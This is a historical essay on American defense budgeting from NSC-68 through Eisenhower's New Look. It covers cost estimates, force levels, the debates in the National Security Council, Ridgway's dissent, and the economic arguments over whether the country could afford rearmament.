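A committee from the agencies concerned first met on May 2, with a deadline of August 1. Its members disagreed about what they were preparing for. *Comments on NSC/68 Programs*, written about the end of May by the National Security Resources Board, which planned for wartime mobilization, assumed that the Soviet Union could deliver a lethal atomic blow by mid-1954 and might well do so. Other agencies thought an attack unlikely or believed that the United States could build defenses quickly enough to postpone the danger. The board thought no defense was likely to be more than half effective, whatever the country spent on it. Its civil defense plan assumed a war in which the services would need 16 million men and women. The board admitted that it had made up this and other assumptions because the Defense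 Department had given it no mobilization plan.

The board's cost table lists $13.7 billion for defense in fiscal 1950 and no defense figure for any later year. Its figures for the other programs can be compared with those from December, though the two tables may not count every item the same way.

| Program | May 1950 estimate | December 1950 estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign military and economic aid, fiscal 1951–1955 | $29.6 billion | $42.0 billion |
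| Civil defense, fiscal 1951–1954 | $8.5 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Stockpiles of raw materials, fiscal 1951–1954 | $4.5 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Information programs, fiscal 1951–1955 | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Armed forces | Left blank after 1950 | Left blank |

Between the two estimates, planned spending on allies rose by more than 40 percent and planned spending on civil defense fell by more than half. Planners were still revising the civil defense figures in December, but the shift fits a strategy of fighting abroad.

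North Korea invaded the South on June 24, Washington time, while the committee was at work. Participants recalled considerable opposition inside the government until then to spending on the scale NSC-68 seemed to require. The committee missed its August deadline and delivered NSC-68/1 on September 21, with an estimated total of $35.3 billion for fiscal 1951, rising to $63.4 billion in fiscal 1953. The 1953 figure was one and a half times the whole federal budget Truman had proposed in January. On September 30 he approved the conclusions of NSC-68 as policy for the next four or five years and sent the cost estimates back for revision by mid-November.

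The Defense Department and the staff of the Joint Chiefs could not agree on new figures in time. In November, Chinese troops attacked in great force and drove the United Nations army back from the Chinese border. Planners moved the target date for the new forces from 1954 to June 1952, and the revised program reached the council in December still without a figure for the armed forces. George Marshall, who had replaced Johnson as secretary of defense, supplied details of the forces but no new costs. Leon Keyserling, the chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers, came closest to giving a total. He believed the economy could afford the program and expected all security spending to peak at an annual rate of about $70 billion in the first half of 1952. In keeping with Acheson's rule of settling the policy before the cost, Truman approved the program on December 14 and, in the same order, asked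 for proposals to enlarge it and speed it up. Two days later he declared a national emergency.

The planners who worked out the costs had also found that the money would not buy what NSC-68 promised. The April paper called for the power to defeat Soviet-directed attacks "of a limited or total character." In September the planners wrote that their forces and cost estimates could not meet the policy if that meant defeating such attacks in any theater Moscow chose without attacking the Soviet Union itself. They warned that an attack on the Soviet periphery might be too large for the new forces even with allied help, and that fighting it would drain American strength without damaging the Soviet Union. NSC-68/4 repeats the admission more plainly. The program was far larger than anything the administration had considered in the spring, but commitments still exceeded means because NSC-68 had based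 them on whatever the Soviet Union might do.

### What the government spent and raised

On July 19, before the formal approval of NSC-68, Truman sent Congress a funding request that his planners treated as both the first installment of the long-term buildup and a response to the emergency in Korea. After the Chinese attack he asked for another $16.8 billion for the Defense Department. He eventually endorsed a fiscal 1951 defense budget of $48.2 billion, more than three and a half times the $13.5 billion that Johnson had been defending in the spring. The budget allowed the services to place orders, but they could not spend it all at once. Actual defense spending was about $24 billion in fiscal 1951 and $46 billion in fiscal 1952.

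| | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defense spending in the fiscal year just ended | $13.7 billion | $52.8 billion |
| Men and women on active duty | 1.46 million | 3.56 million |
| Army divisions | 10 | 20 |
| Air Force wings | 48 | 106 |

The Korean War accounts for less of the buildup than the timing suggests. By the usual estimate, the war cost about $30 billion, roughly a quarter of all defense spending in fiscal 1951 through 1953. That share is imprecise because the same training camps and factories served both the war and the general buildup. The Army kept six divisions in Korea for most of the war, and during 1951 it also sent four to Germany to join the one already there. Planners had intended a broader buildup from the start. In September 1950 they wrote that an end to the fighting in Korea would not appreciably change their estimates, and in the December program they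 assumed that it would end by the following summer. When the fighting continued, the forces grew larger than planned. About 3.6 million people were in uniform in June 1952, compared with a target of 3.2 million.

Nitze recalled that most of the additional money went to enlarging conventional forces and making them readier to fight. The rest strengthened the atomic force and armed the allies. The North Atlantic alliance, until then mainly a political promise, acquired a military command under Eisenhower. Adjusted for inflation, American military spending has never returned to its pre-1950 level.

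### Objections at the time, and Nitze's replies

The earliest criticism came from inside the State Department. In *Memorandum by the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for European Affairs*, Llewellyn Thompson told Acheson that he agreed with much of the draft's analysis but did not think the conclusions followed from it. The draft recommended a sharp increase in military spending without describing existing programs or showing how far they fell short. Thompson suspected that a proper survey would show no need for a very great increase, only for better use of current money. He wanted a board of senior officials and congressional leaders to examine the question. He was right about the gap, and the finished paper did not fill it. It contains pages on Soviet and American production of steel, aluminum and oil, but nothing on how many divisions the country had or needed.

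Kennan and Charles Bohlen, the department's other leading expert on the Soviet Union, objected to the account of Soviet aims. Bohlen insisted that Soviet leaders cared most about their own hold on power, then about their satellites, and then about spreading communism. Nitze rewrote the passage to follow this order more closely, and the final text begins with power at home. He admitted that he never satisfied either man, which is understandable, because the next sentence of the final text makes worldwide expansion a requirement of the first two aims, so the order doesn't affect the argument.

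According to Northern Virginia Community College's *Notes on NSC-68*, Kennan also thought that Stalin had no grand design for conquest and was afraid of overextending Russian power. He opposed writing a paper like NSC-68 at all, because he thought it would make American policy too rigid, simple and militaristic. A strategy that depends on judging each case separately is hard to write down as a general directive, and Kennan preferred to leave the judging to people like himself. Truman's budget office and the armed services could not plan that way, since they had to decide years ahead how many men to train and what to build.

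William Schaub of the Bureau of the Budget attacked NSC-68 in May 1950. He thought that dividing the world into freedom and slavery misdescribed the choice as many countries saw it, especially in Asia, where people were more concerned with poverty and bad government. He also doubted that the Soviet Union was gaining the military upper hand, given the American lead in bombers, atomic bombs and naval power. NSC-68 had already argued that the atomic lead would soon matter less, but it had no comparable answer to his first objection. It recommended economic aid only as a supplement to a military program, and the aid estimates of December put arms at about three quarters of the total.

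In his 1993 lecture, Nitze responded to the common and lasting belief that the drafters of NSC-68 had expected a Soviet attack in 1954. He said they knew of no Soviet timetable and had identified 1954 only as the point when the danger would increase if the United States did nothing. The text supports him. However, the National Security Resources Board had planned its shelters and stockpiles around a possible attack by that date, so the misreading began among the officials responsible for carrying out the policy.

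He also denied that NSC-68 had broken with earlier policy, arguing that it reaffirmed the objectives of NSC-20/4, the paper that Forrestal had requested in 1948 and Kennan had largely shaped, and changed only the level of effort and the emphasis on American military strength. This is an accurate comparison of the two texts, and the conclusions of NSC-68 even copy the earlier paper's warning about excessive spending on arms. But a week after the council adopted NSC-20/4, Forrestal cited it in asking for a defense budget of $16.9 billion, and Truman refused. The same objectives were compatible with a budget of about $14 billion in 1949 and one of $48 billion two years later, which suggests that changing the level of effort was itself a change of policy.

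Nitze also conceded that the intelligence agencies had overestimated the Soviet army. They had credited it with 175 combat-ready divisions, but later found that only a third were at full strength, a third were at half strength, and the rest were skeleton units. That is equivalent to roughly 90 full divisions, about half the ground threat that Nitze and his colleagues had believed they faced. He did not think this undermined the paper, because they had seen the contest as an ideological conflict in which the Soviet side could not compromise, rather than a dispute over particular territories or resources. He acknowledged that others had thought this judgment wrong, and left it to historians to decide.

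## Eisenhower's spending limit and the forces cut to fit it

Dwight Eisenhower campaigned for president in 1952 on a promise of "both security and solvency." He told voters that national security cost about $60 billion a year, and that the government could make its largest savings there without weakening the country's defenses. Once in office, he and his budget officials decided roughly how much the government could spend on the military, then asked the services what forces that money would buy. Before 1950, Truman had also set the limit first, though Eisenhower's was more than twice as high.

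### The inherited plans and the first targets

Truman's officials left Eisenhower plans for higher spending. On January 19, 1953, his last full day in office, Truman received NSC 141, a review by his secretaries of state and defense and his director of foreign aid. Watson (1998) recounts in *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1953-1954* that the three officials recommended stronger air and civil defenses at home and more economic and military aid abroad, but gave no costs. Eisenhower later put the increase at about $20 billion. Truman's final budget, for fiscal 1954, already projected military spending of $45.5 billion and a federal deficit of nearly $10 billion. It would have expanded the Air Force from 98 wings, its main combat units, to 133, on the way to an eventual 143. In March the Joint Chiefs warned that American forces were barely adequate for current conditions and could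 not cope with a new crisis.

Joseph Dodge, Eisenhower's budget director, based his spending limits on revenue. In February he told the National Security Council that he saw no prospect of a balanced budget before 1958 even without NSC 141, and the council gave that paper no further consideration. At a meeting on March 4 he proposed balancing the budget by fiscal 1955. According to a State Department note on the meeting, he assumed that foreign aid would fall to $4 billion by 1955 and other security programs would shrink slightly. The remaining cuts would come from the military program, which would drop to $41.2 billion in fiscal 1954 and $34.6 billion in 1955.

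The deputy secretary of defense divided these totals among the services and asked each what it could maintain. The Army said it would have to shrink from 20 divisions to 12 by fiscal 1955, and the Air Force said it would fall to 79 wings. The Joint Chiefs called the limits "a grave threat to the survival of our allies" and concluded that the government would have to reexamine its objectives. Charles Wilson, the new secretary of defense, forwarded their conclusions as essentially correct, though he thought the services had somewhat overstated the effects. The council gave up on balancing the budget by 1955.

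In April the council adopted a gentler decline in spending, to $43.2 billion in fiscal 1954, $40 billion in 1955, $35 billion in 1956 and $33 billion a year after that. It also stopped building toward a target year, as Truman's planners had done, first for 1954 and then for 1952. Eisenhower told reporters on April 30 that defense was not "a matter of maximum strength for a single date," but of protection that the country could keep up for as long as the danger lasted. Without a target year, the government had less need to stockpile finished weapons, and the new program favored factories that could expand their output if war came. The first year's savings came mostly from the Air Force, whose request for new money fell from $16.8 billion to $11.7 billion. The Army's request rose because the Korean War was still using up ammunition.

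In June the council approved an interim statement of policy, which its executive secretary circulated to the departments as *Restatement of Basic National Security Policy* (Lay, 1953). It named two principal threats to the United States: communist power, and the serious weakening of the economy that might result from the cost of opposing that power over many years. The council ranked the Soviet threat first but acknowledged that a greater emphasis on sound finance might mean taking greater risks against the Soviet Union.

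### Project Solarium

Some of Eisenhower's supporters wanted more than a cheaper version of Truman's policy. During the campaign, Dulles had spoken of peacefully liberating the countries under Soviet control. In May 1953, Eisenhower and his advisers met in the White House solarium and agreed to have three teams of officers and civilians each make the best case for a different strategy. The teams reported to the National Security Council on July 16.

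| Team and chairman | Strategy | Cost, by the team's own account | What the council kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: George Kennan | Continue containment, with bolder diplomacy and cautious encouragement of strains in the Soviet system | Some increase at first | The central aims: American military strength, unity with allies, and aid to noncommunist countries |
| B: Major General James McCormack | Draw a line around the Soviet bloc and treat any advance across it as the start of general war | More efficient forces, though not necessarily cheaper ones | A list of areas where a Soviet advance would mean war |
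| C: Vice Admiral R. L. Conolly | Break up the Soviet bloc by subversion, pressure and threats of force | $60 billion a year at first, falling to $45 billion by fiscal 1958 | Some of the aggressive measures, without the goal of liberation |

McCormack's team argued that without a clear warning the United States would face an endless succession of "costly small wars," and that a single rule would also let the services build their forces for one purpose. But the team's line protected every area not already under communist control. The proposal therefore combined the unlimited commitments of NSC-68 with an asymmetrical response, threatening general war based on atomic weapons wherever an attack came.

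Conolly's team thought time was working against the United States. It expected most allies to recoil from its strategy but return once it began to succeed. Kennan's team thought events were already moving in America's favor and wanted to keep the allies close.

On July 30 the council decided to combine parts of all three reports and gave the drafting to its Planning Board, a committee of officials from the departments concerned. The pressure for a spending limit came from Dodge and from George Humphrey, the secretary of the treasury, rather than from any of the teams. Even Kennan, who had once ranked interests in a way that promised to make containment affordable, signed a report which stated that "the United States can afford to survive" and predicted that costs would rise at first.

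### The new chiefs' proposal

Eisenhower also changed his military advisers. The terms of most of the Joint Chiefs were ending, and Senator Taft, among others, thought the men who had built Truman's program would resist cutting it. Admiral Arthur Radford became chairman, and General Matthew Ridgway took over the Army, Admiral Robert Carney the Navy, and General Nathan Twining the Air Force. In July Eisenhower asked the four for a new review that recognized "the urgent need for a really austere basis" in military preparation.

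The chiefs finished their review during a two-day cruise on the navy secretary's yacht and reported on August 8. They found the forces spread too thinly around the edges of the communist world, with little in reserve at home. They proposed to give first priority to defending the United States and to the power to retaliate, and to bring many troops home from overseas. This would eventually save some money, since soldiers cost less to keep at home and the Army could disband some of the returning units. But the chiefs saw no chance of a balanced budget within two years, and they had not yet calculated how large the forces should be.

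When they explained the idea to the council on August 27, they emphasized that the United States would keep its alliances and foreign bases. Ridgway and Carney said they had endorsed it only as a subject for study. Carney called it the best plan possible under the expected budget, but said he would enlarge the forces if he had enough men and money.

### The meeting of October 7, 1953

The Planning Board met five times in September without agreeing on a text, then sent the council a draft, NSC 162, with rival versions of the disputed paragraphs. The record of the council's debate (National Security Council, 1953) is a summary that a staff member wrote the next day, so it may not always use the speakers' own words.

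Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's assistant for national security, described the disagreement as one between Side A and Side B. Side A held that the threat came from Soviet hostility and military power. It agreed that the country needed a sound economy, but thought the government had to meet the necessary costs of security first. Side B saw two threats, Soviet power from outside and a weakened economy and changed way of life from within, and held that policy had to balance them. Wilson asked who was on which side, but Eisenhower preferred not to know. The Treasury and the Bureau of the Budget plainly supported Side B.

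Eisenhower asked whether Side A would hold to its position if it led to general mobilization and government control of the economy. Cutler thought this was implied, and Eisenhower called the draft's language hedging. Eisenhower was concerned about how long the effort would last. He said Americans would accept almost any sacrifice for a year or two, but an indefinite effort would require compulsion. He added that the United States "could lick the whole world" if it were willing to adopt Hitler's system.

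Humphrey took the argument about time further. The Truman administration had chosen a date and tried desperately to rearm by then. Humphrey argued that the country had to spend less and do less than it was doing if the threat was going to last for many years, but ought to spend more if the council really expected war within a year. He admitted that nobody had all the necessary facts about either the Soviet threat or the economic one.

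Dulles objected that the council had no precise estimate of what the defense of the alliance would cost, so a decision to balance the budget and cut taxes, regardless of what else had to be given up, would be "reached in the dark." He asked why officials proposed drastic cuts only in defense while the government spent $2 billion a year supporting farm prices. He called insistence on a completely balanced budget doctrinaire and blamed it for the collapse of Herbert Hoover's administration. Humphrey answered that higher taxes could also balance the budget and that he was asking only for a direction. Dulles replied that if this was the Treasury's view, it was all he could ask.

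Wilson disliked Side B's wording but did not want to defend NSC 141. He said it would be "a terrible day" if the administration told Americans it was putting a balanced budget ahead of their defense. Living standards had never been higher, and he thought it foolish to claim the country could spend no more. When Wilson spoke of saving "a couple of billion dollars," Eisenhower reminded him that the previous administration had wanted another $20 billion.

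The Joint Chiefs had argued most bluntly, in their written comments, that the country should do what was needed against the Soviet Union even if it changed the American way of life. Eisenhower and Humphrey disagreed, but both thought the chiefs had at least stated the choice clearly. Harold Stassen, who ran foreign aid, suggested doing as much as possible without changing that way of life. Wilson accepted this formula, but Humphrey did not, saying the government could "mulct the country for five years but not for twenty." Stassen asked whether it had been mulcting the country or building it.

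The two sides were closer than their labels suggest. Nobody in the discussion wanted NSC 141's extra $20 billion, and nobody proposed giving up the country's security for a balanced budget. They disagreed about whether to start from the forces the country needed or from the money it could expect to raise. Eisenhower had the stronger argument about duration, because a military program that the public would support for only two years was a poor answer to a danger that might last twenty. Dulles was right that the council was choosing a limit without knowing what it would have to give up. Neither Humphrey nor Dodge said at what level spending would begin to damage the economy.

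Eisenhower ended the first dispute by taking a passage from later in the draft that both sides already accepted and moving it to the first page. The passage defined the basic problem as meeting the Soviet threat while avoiding "seriously weakening the United States economy or undermining our fundamental values and institutions." The economy stayed at the front of the paper, but as a constraint on how the country met the Soviet threat rather than as a second threat.

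In the council's dispute over money, Side A was willing to maintain or raise taxes, while Side B wanted to cut spending and hold taxes to the levels due in January 1954. Eisenhower asked whether anyone wanted to argue for higher taxes with Daniel Reed, who chaired the House tax-writing committee, and the room laughed. The council then kept both positions by adopting two of Side A's paragraphs and adding one of Side B's.

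### The economic provisions of NSC 162/2

Eisenhower approved the final paper, NSC 162/2, on October 30. Its first spending provision states that paying for defense should not seriously impair the economy through inflation or by weakening incentives (National Security Council, 1953). The second requires the United States to "meet the necessary costs of the policies essential for its security," at the lowest level consistent with those policies. The third, from Side B, calls for a determined effort to balance, or substantially balance, the federal budget unless the world situation changes fundamentally. The council dropped Side B's limit on taxes.

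The council reasoned that a healthy economy supported both arms production and free institutions, and that excessive spending would harm it whether the government borrowed or taxed to pay for it. Borrowing could cause lasting inflation, which would discourage saving and eventually require controls. Taxation would weaken the incentives to work and invest. The budget gave some grounds for worry. The government had run a deficit of $9.4 billion in fiscal 1953 with taxes near their wartime peak, and existing law would soon reduce revenue by up to $8 billion a year.

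The council conceded that nobody could determine in advance "the level or duration of government expenditures" at which serious damage would begin. It claimed only that the danger of a mistake grew with spending and was already substantial. It also allowed the government to depart from these rules in a recession or for an overriding national purpose. The paper set no figure, and the limit that the services had to obey came from the budgets that followed.

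### From revenue to divisions

On October 2, while the council was still working on NSC 162, the Joint Chiefs recommended forces of about 3.5 million people for fiscal 1955, almost no reduction. They explained that neither the country's foreign commitments nor the threat had changed. The resulting budget came to $43 billion, against a target of $40 billion, and the council sent it back.

Wilson then changed the instructions on October 16. He asked the chiefs to plan forces of 2.5 to 3 million people through fiscal 1957, to take their financial guidance from the Treasury and the Bureau of the Budget, and to assume that they could use nuclear weapons whenever it was militarily advantageous. A committee of officers under Lieutenant General Frank Everest took the government's expected revenue for 1957 and subtracted civilian programs, atomic energy and foreign aid. That left $33.8 billion, and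 the committee designed forces to fit. The Army's members protested that treating the figures as ceilings required unduly optimistic assumptions. They accepted 14 divisions only by assuming that Japan would have eight of its own by 1957.

In December the chiefs agreed on a 1957 force of 2.815 million people, with 14 Army divisions and 137 Air Force wings, at a cost of $32.9 billion. Ridgway later described the result to Congress as "a directed verdict," because the chiefs had begun with fixed ceilings on people and money. A year later, when the Army asked for a large increase, Eisenhower refused and ordered the services to reach the 1957 personnel total a year early. He later restored 35,000 positions, most of them in the Army.

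| | 1953 | 1955 | 1956 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Department spending, fiscal year | $43.9 billion | $35.5 billion | $35.8 billion |
| Army | $16.6 billion | $8.9 billion | $8.7 billion |
| Navy and Marine Corps | $11.6 billion | $9.7 billion | $9.7 billion |
| Air Force | $15.2 billion | $16.4 billion | $16.7 billion |
| People on active duty, June 30 | 3.56 million | 2.94 million | 2.81 million |
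| Army personnel, June 30 | 1.53 million | 1.11 million | 1.03 million |
| Army divisions, June 30 | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Air Force wings, June 30 | 106 | 121 | 131 |

These totals, from Watson's tables, cover only Defense Department spending. The $52.8 billion given for fiscal 1953 in the account of Truman's buildup is based on a broader definition of defense.

Between 1953 and 1956, annual spending fell by $8.1 billion, and the Army's budget fell by $7.9 billion. The Navy's savings more than covered the increase for the Air Force. The division count is misleading because the Army lost a third of its soldiers but only two of its divisions. Under the plans for mid-1955, three of the 20 divisions trained recruits, and two were divisions mainly in name, made up of scattered units that stayed at their posts. That left 15 divisions that could be sent to a war, and the plans for 1956 left 13.

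Some of the reduction would have come under any president, because the Korean War ended with an armistice in July 1953. But Eisenhower did not return to Truman's old ceiling. In 1955 the Defense Department was still spending more than two and a half times what the government had spent on defense in fiscal 1950.

In March 1953 the services had predicted that Dodge's original target would leave the Army with 12 divisions and the Air Force with 79 wings. Spending in fiscal 1955 came within $1 billion of that target, but the Army still had 15 deployable divisions and the Air Force had 121 wings. This comparison makes the administration look somewhat better than it should, because the services had made their estimates while the war continued, and in 1955 they were still spending money that Congress had approved in earlier years. The Air Force also received nearly $5 billion more than its provisional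 share in March 1953, mostly at the Army's expense. Even so, Wilson's suspicion that the services had overstated the damage looks justified.

### Whether commitments shrank with the forces

Under NSC 162/2, the United States would go to war over an attack on any member of the North Atlantic alliance, West Germany, Berlin, Japan, the Philippines, Australia, New Zealand, the Latin American republics or South Korea. The council judged that an attack on Indochina or Taiwan would probably also lead to war. Acheson had left both South Korea and Taiwan outside his defense line in January 1950, so the list had grown since the last period of tight military budgets.

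According to the National Security Council (1953) record of the October 29 meeting to adopt the paper, Carney objected to giving retaliatory power first priority while the country's commitments remained the same. Humphrey demanded to know when the time for a change would come, and Carney answered, "when you change our commitments."

Dulles lost patience with this. He said the United States had promised to go to war if the Soviet Union attacked a member of the alliance, but had not promised to keep any particular number of troops in Europe. If the Soviets attacked Norway, he said, the Americans would probably strike back somewhere that suited them better. On this definition, the administration could withdraw soldiers and still keep its commitments. The Norwegians might have defined the commitment differently, since they presumably wanted the alliance to defend their country as well as retaliate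 for an attack on it.

Even by Dulles's definition, commitments increased. In 1954, after the French defeat in Indochina, the United States took a leading part in founding the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization (SEATO), whose members included Thailand and Pakistan, neither of which had been on the list of October 1953. In December 1954 the United States also signed a defense treaty with Chiang Kai-shek's government on Taiwan, formally promising a response that had previously been only probable. The history of the Joint Chiefs of Staff for 1955 and 1956 describes Chinese communist pressure on Chiang's offshore islands at the time, which officials thought might be a prelude to an attack on Taiwan itself.

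The administration did show some restraint. It accepted an armistice that left Korea divided, and it did not send American troops to save the French in Indochina. Its policy statement of June 1953 had already ruled out direct intervention there, except possibly if China attacked or the situation changed fundamentally. But within months of the French defeat, the United States took on new obligations in the region through SEATO.

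Bringing troops home from Europe proved difficult. At the October 7 meeting, Side B wanted an early decision on whether to start bringing most American land forces home over the next few years. Dulles warned that a clumsy withdrawal could cause "the complete collapse of our coalition in Europe." Eisenhower said that the United States had sent the divisions as an emergency measure and never meant them to stay indefinitely, but that an abrupt departure would destroy European morale. The council sympathized with the proposal but left it out of the paper for fear of a leak. NSC 162/2 says that American forces are overextended but that any major withdrawal from Europe or the Far East would seriously weaken the alliance.

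The Navy, Marine and Air Force officers on Everest's committee wanted to cut the five divisions in Europe to three by 1957, and the Army's officers refused to name a number. All five were still there when Defense Department officials later presented force plans up to mid-1959, according to a briefing in the human rights group ICAAD's collection of nuclear documents. The Army withdrew more from the Far East, where it had kept six divisions in Korea alone for most of the war. By mid-1955 the United States had three divisions in the whole region, and Wilson planned to remove one.

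Allied soldiers were supposed to fill the gap, and NSC 162/2 assigned them most of the ground fighting in local wars. In October 1953 Eisenhower refused to promise steady cuts in military aid to Europe while he was "desperately trying to add twelve German divisions" to its defenses. Those divisions took longer than he hoped. France rejected the plan for a joint European army in 1954, and West Germany joined the North Atlantic alliance the following year, before it had an army. Even with the planned German troops, the National Security Council expected that a full-scale Soviet attack would initially take a considerable part of Western Europe. The war plans of 1948 were based on the same expectation.

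Humphrey objected on October 29 that the Europeans were going broke on their current military spending, and that it was unwise to ask them to do what the United States could not do itself. If they overspent, he said, the United States would ultimately have to pay. His colleagues kept the passage urging the allies to build the largest forces they could.

### Ridgway's dissent

Ridgway had accepted the first New Look budgets in public, with visible reluctance. Time reported that when a senator asked him in 1954 whether he was satisfied, he hesitated, then explained that a career officer accepts a decision from proper authority as sound. In June 1955, as he retired, he wrote to Wilson that "present United States military forces cannot support fully America's diplomacy." He wanted a mobile force in which no single service dominated. He argued that as both sides accumulated nuclear weapons, each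 would deter the other from using them, and smaller, non-nuclear wars would become more likely.

Watson reconstructs how the Army arrived at its request for 28 divisions. In late 1954 the Army was planning to reorganize into 24 combat divisions. Five would be training recruits, three would be in the Far East, one would form a reserve for the Western Hemisphere, and two could not leave their stations. That left 13 for every other purpose. But the United States had told its European allies that it could have 17 divisions ready for them within six months of the start of a war. The Army therefore asked for 28, which would leave 17 after the same deductions. This larger force would have needed about 1.35 million soldiers, a third more than the Army had in mid-1956.

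The calculation depended on treating the 17 divisions as a commitment, as Ridgway did. The allies had never formally accepted the offer, and Dulles would not have counted it. Still, the Joint Chiefs as a body partly supported Ridgway. When Wilson asked for alternative plans for stationing the forces, they replied in January 1955 that they could not recommend any unless American commitments or strategy changed. In March they reported that the Army and Navy were still overextended and that the home reserve the New Look was supposed to create did not exist.

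When Ridgway's letter leaked that summer, Time quoted Wilson calling it "not very important" and Eisenhower describing the Army's view as "in a sense, parochial." Wilson also announced that he would not spend the money Congress had voted for 22,000 more marines than the president wanted.

The other chiefs had set out their views earlier in 1955. Radford admitted that the reserve was missing but wanted allied troops to make up for it. He thought the most likely dangers were infiltration and subversion, which more troops would do little to prevent. Twining accepted some risk in the approved force levels and was reassured by the German and Japanese forces he expected soon. Carney's view was closer to Ridgway's. He told Congress that the Navy could manage with its figures if the New Look's assumptions proved correct, but that he might ask for a review if trouble in the Far East kept his ships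 there.

Eisenhower had given a more specific answer in January, in a public letter to Wilson. He argued that ships and aircraft could carry only so many soldiers overseas in the first months of a war, so the country could keep a smaller standing army and rely more on reserves. This was a fair reply to a demand for 28 divisions, but his budgets were making the shortage of transport worse. The Navy was reducing its amphibious ships from 223 to 151, which cut the force it could land from two divisions to one and a third. The Air Force had lowered its goal for troop-carrier wings from 17 to 11. When money ran short, both services had chosen to protect their combat units over the transport the Army needed to reach a war.

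Ridgway also challenged the idea that the country had to choose. In the passage that Time printed, he wrote that the free world had "ample resources" to meet whatever form of aggression the Soviets chose. He based this claim on the free world's larger supply of manpower, but that did not answer Humphrey's objection about money. Ridgway had always maintained that soldiers were not competent to judge financial matters.

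## Whether the economy could bear more defense spending

Ridgway thought the American economy could support whatever forces the country needed, while Humphrey thought that spending at the level of Truman's last budgets would ruin it within twenty years. Neither offered much evidence. Leon Keyserling, an original member of the Council of Economic Advisers who became its chairman in 1950, made the fullest argument for higher spending.

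### Keyserling's case for growth

Keyserling made this argument before NSC-68 was written. In the summer of 1949, Truman's budget director proposed cutting the military budget. Fordham (1997), in *Domestic Politics, International Pressure, and Policy Change*, quotes Keyserling telling Truman that August that the economy could sustain any military outlays vital to the country's objectives, and that the government should adopt policies to ensure it could. Edwin Nourse, then chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers, disagreed. He told the National Security Council in September that running a big deficit while business was booming was "no less a risk" than the diplomatic and military dangers. Truman made the cuts. But business was not booming that autumn, as the country was in a recession and unemployment had reached its highest level since the war.

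Keyserling's argument began with the recession, which had left workers and factories idle. They could produce weapons without reducing other production. Defense orders would raise output, and the people and firms that earned more from them would spend more in turn. The government could then take part of the additional output for defense and leave the rest to civilians. According to *Dynamic Scouring II* (2015), an essay on an economics blog, Keyserling recalled advising Nitze to pay for the buildup by "siphoning off" part of the growth it generated. If this account is right, Truman was asking Keyserling to review his own idea when he requested his help in April 1950 with reviewing the economic implications of NSC-68.

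The argument that the economy could bear more defense spending has a modest version and a bold one. In the modest version, the economy will grow anyway, and the government can take a large share of the growth. In the bold version, the buildup itself creates the output that pays for it. Economists test the bold version with the multiplier, the increase in national output for each additional dollar of government spending. If the multiplier is *m*, each additional dollar of defense spending changes the output left for civilians by *m* − 1 dollars, which is a gain of 50 cents when *m* is 1.5 and a loss of 40 cents when *m* is 0.6.

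By the end of 1950 the idle capacity was mostly gone. *The Economics of National Defense*, published by Keyserling's Council of Economic Advisers in December 1950, acknowledged that the country had been close to full use of its workers and factories by the middle of the year, so it relied on growth to support more defense spending. The country had given more than 40 percent of its output to the military at the peak of the Second World War and come out richer, while in late 1950 it was giving about 7 percent. The council thought a larger labor force, longer hours and better technology could raise total output by 25 percent in five years, or about 4.6 percent a year, well above the usual peacetime rate. It warned that the supply of consumer goods would not grow for a year or two and would probably fall slightly.

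*Notes on Keyserling File* (2009), from the same blog, describes Keyserling as recognizing no limits on growth, whether from deficits, inflation or resources. That is hard to reconcile with the 1950 report, which is largely about inflation. The council explained that higher production alone could not prevent inflation, because workers paid to make tanks would spend their wages on the same supply of civilian goods and push up prices. Its main remedy was to tax away the extra income. It wanted a balanced budget, and it called borrowing acceptable for a short effort but dangerous for a long one.

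### Eisenhower's case for a limit

Eisenhower did not deny that the country could produce more weapons, but he argued, as NSC 162/2 had, that decades of heavy spending would bring inflation and controls, or taxes that discouraged work and investment. Either way, officials would direct more and more of the economy, and the country would lose some of the freedom it was arming to protect.

In the National Security Council debate of October 1953, he said the country needed "a sound dollar" in the long run, and that its capacity for defense depended on it. He also wanted Americans to know at what point diminishing returns would become severe enough "to prove fatal." Arthur Flemming, who ran the Office of Defense Mobilization, was less troubled by higher taxes and more controls, and said he would favor them if the Soviet threat required them.

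The fear of controls came from recent experience. The government had controlled prices and wages for much of the Korean War, and the new administration had removed them in early 1953. Stassen reminded Eisenhower at the same meeting that he had "freed up" the economy over the previous eight months.

### Production, taxes and time

Both sides tended to use "afford" to cover what the economy could produce, what voters would pay, and how long they would keep paying. In the Second World War the United States gave 40 percent of its output to the military, so 10 or 15 percent was plainly within its physical capacity. But the wartime effort was short, it relied on rationing, and nearly everyone supported the war, so it does not show what voters would pay in the Cold War or for how long.

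Keyserling's council was less confident about voters. It ended its report by asking whether Americans who had let their sons go to the front would also accept "the infinitely lesser hardship of economic restraint." It wondered whether business would insist on record profits, farmers on high price supports and unions on peacetime raises. The council warned that the program would fail if every group demanded to be the last to make a sacrifice.

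The council and Eisenhower both expected the defense burden to last for many years. The council concluded that the country should pay through taxes, and Eisenhower concluded that it should spend less. They therefore disagreed about whether a democracy would tolerate wartime taxes for a generation without a general war, which was a narrower dispute than one over deficits and sound money. The council could not settle it with figures on steel or manpower. Eisenhower had only his political judgment, but he was probably better placed to judge the question than the economists were.

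### How the government paid for the Korean buildup

At first the government followed the council's advice. Congress raised personal income taxes in 1950 and again in 1951, increased the corporate tax rate in stages from 38 to 52 percent, and added a tax on excess profits. Ramey and Zubairy (2018), in *Government Spending Multipliers in Good Times and in Bad*, note that tax increases paid for most of the Korean War, whereas the government had financed both world wars with taxes and borrowing. The government ran a surplus in fiscal 1951, a moderate deficit in 1952, and the large deficit that worried Dodge in 1953.

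The Council of Economic Advisers reported that prices, wages and credit had risen sharply after the invasion of South Korea, long before the government placed more defense orders. Households and firms remembered the shortages of World War II and stocked up because they expected more. Consumer prices were about 8 percent higher on average in 1951 than in 1950. The government imposed a general freeze on prices and wages in January 1951. In March the Federal Reserve, which had been holding interest rates down to make federal borrowing cheaper, reached an agreement with the Treasury that freed it to raise them. Inflation fell to about 2 percent in 1952 and about 1 percent in 1953.

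This sequence does not fit Eisenhower's theory well. The worst inflation came while the budget was in surplus, and prices were nearly stable when defense spending and the deficit peaked. Controls may have held some prices down, but inflation did not surge again after the government removed them. But Eisenhower was right that a rapid buildup could lead to controls, even with a balanced budget.

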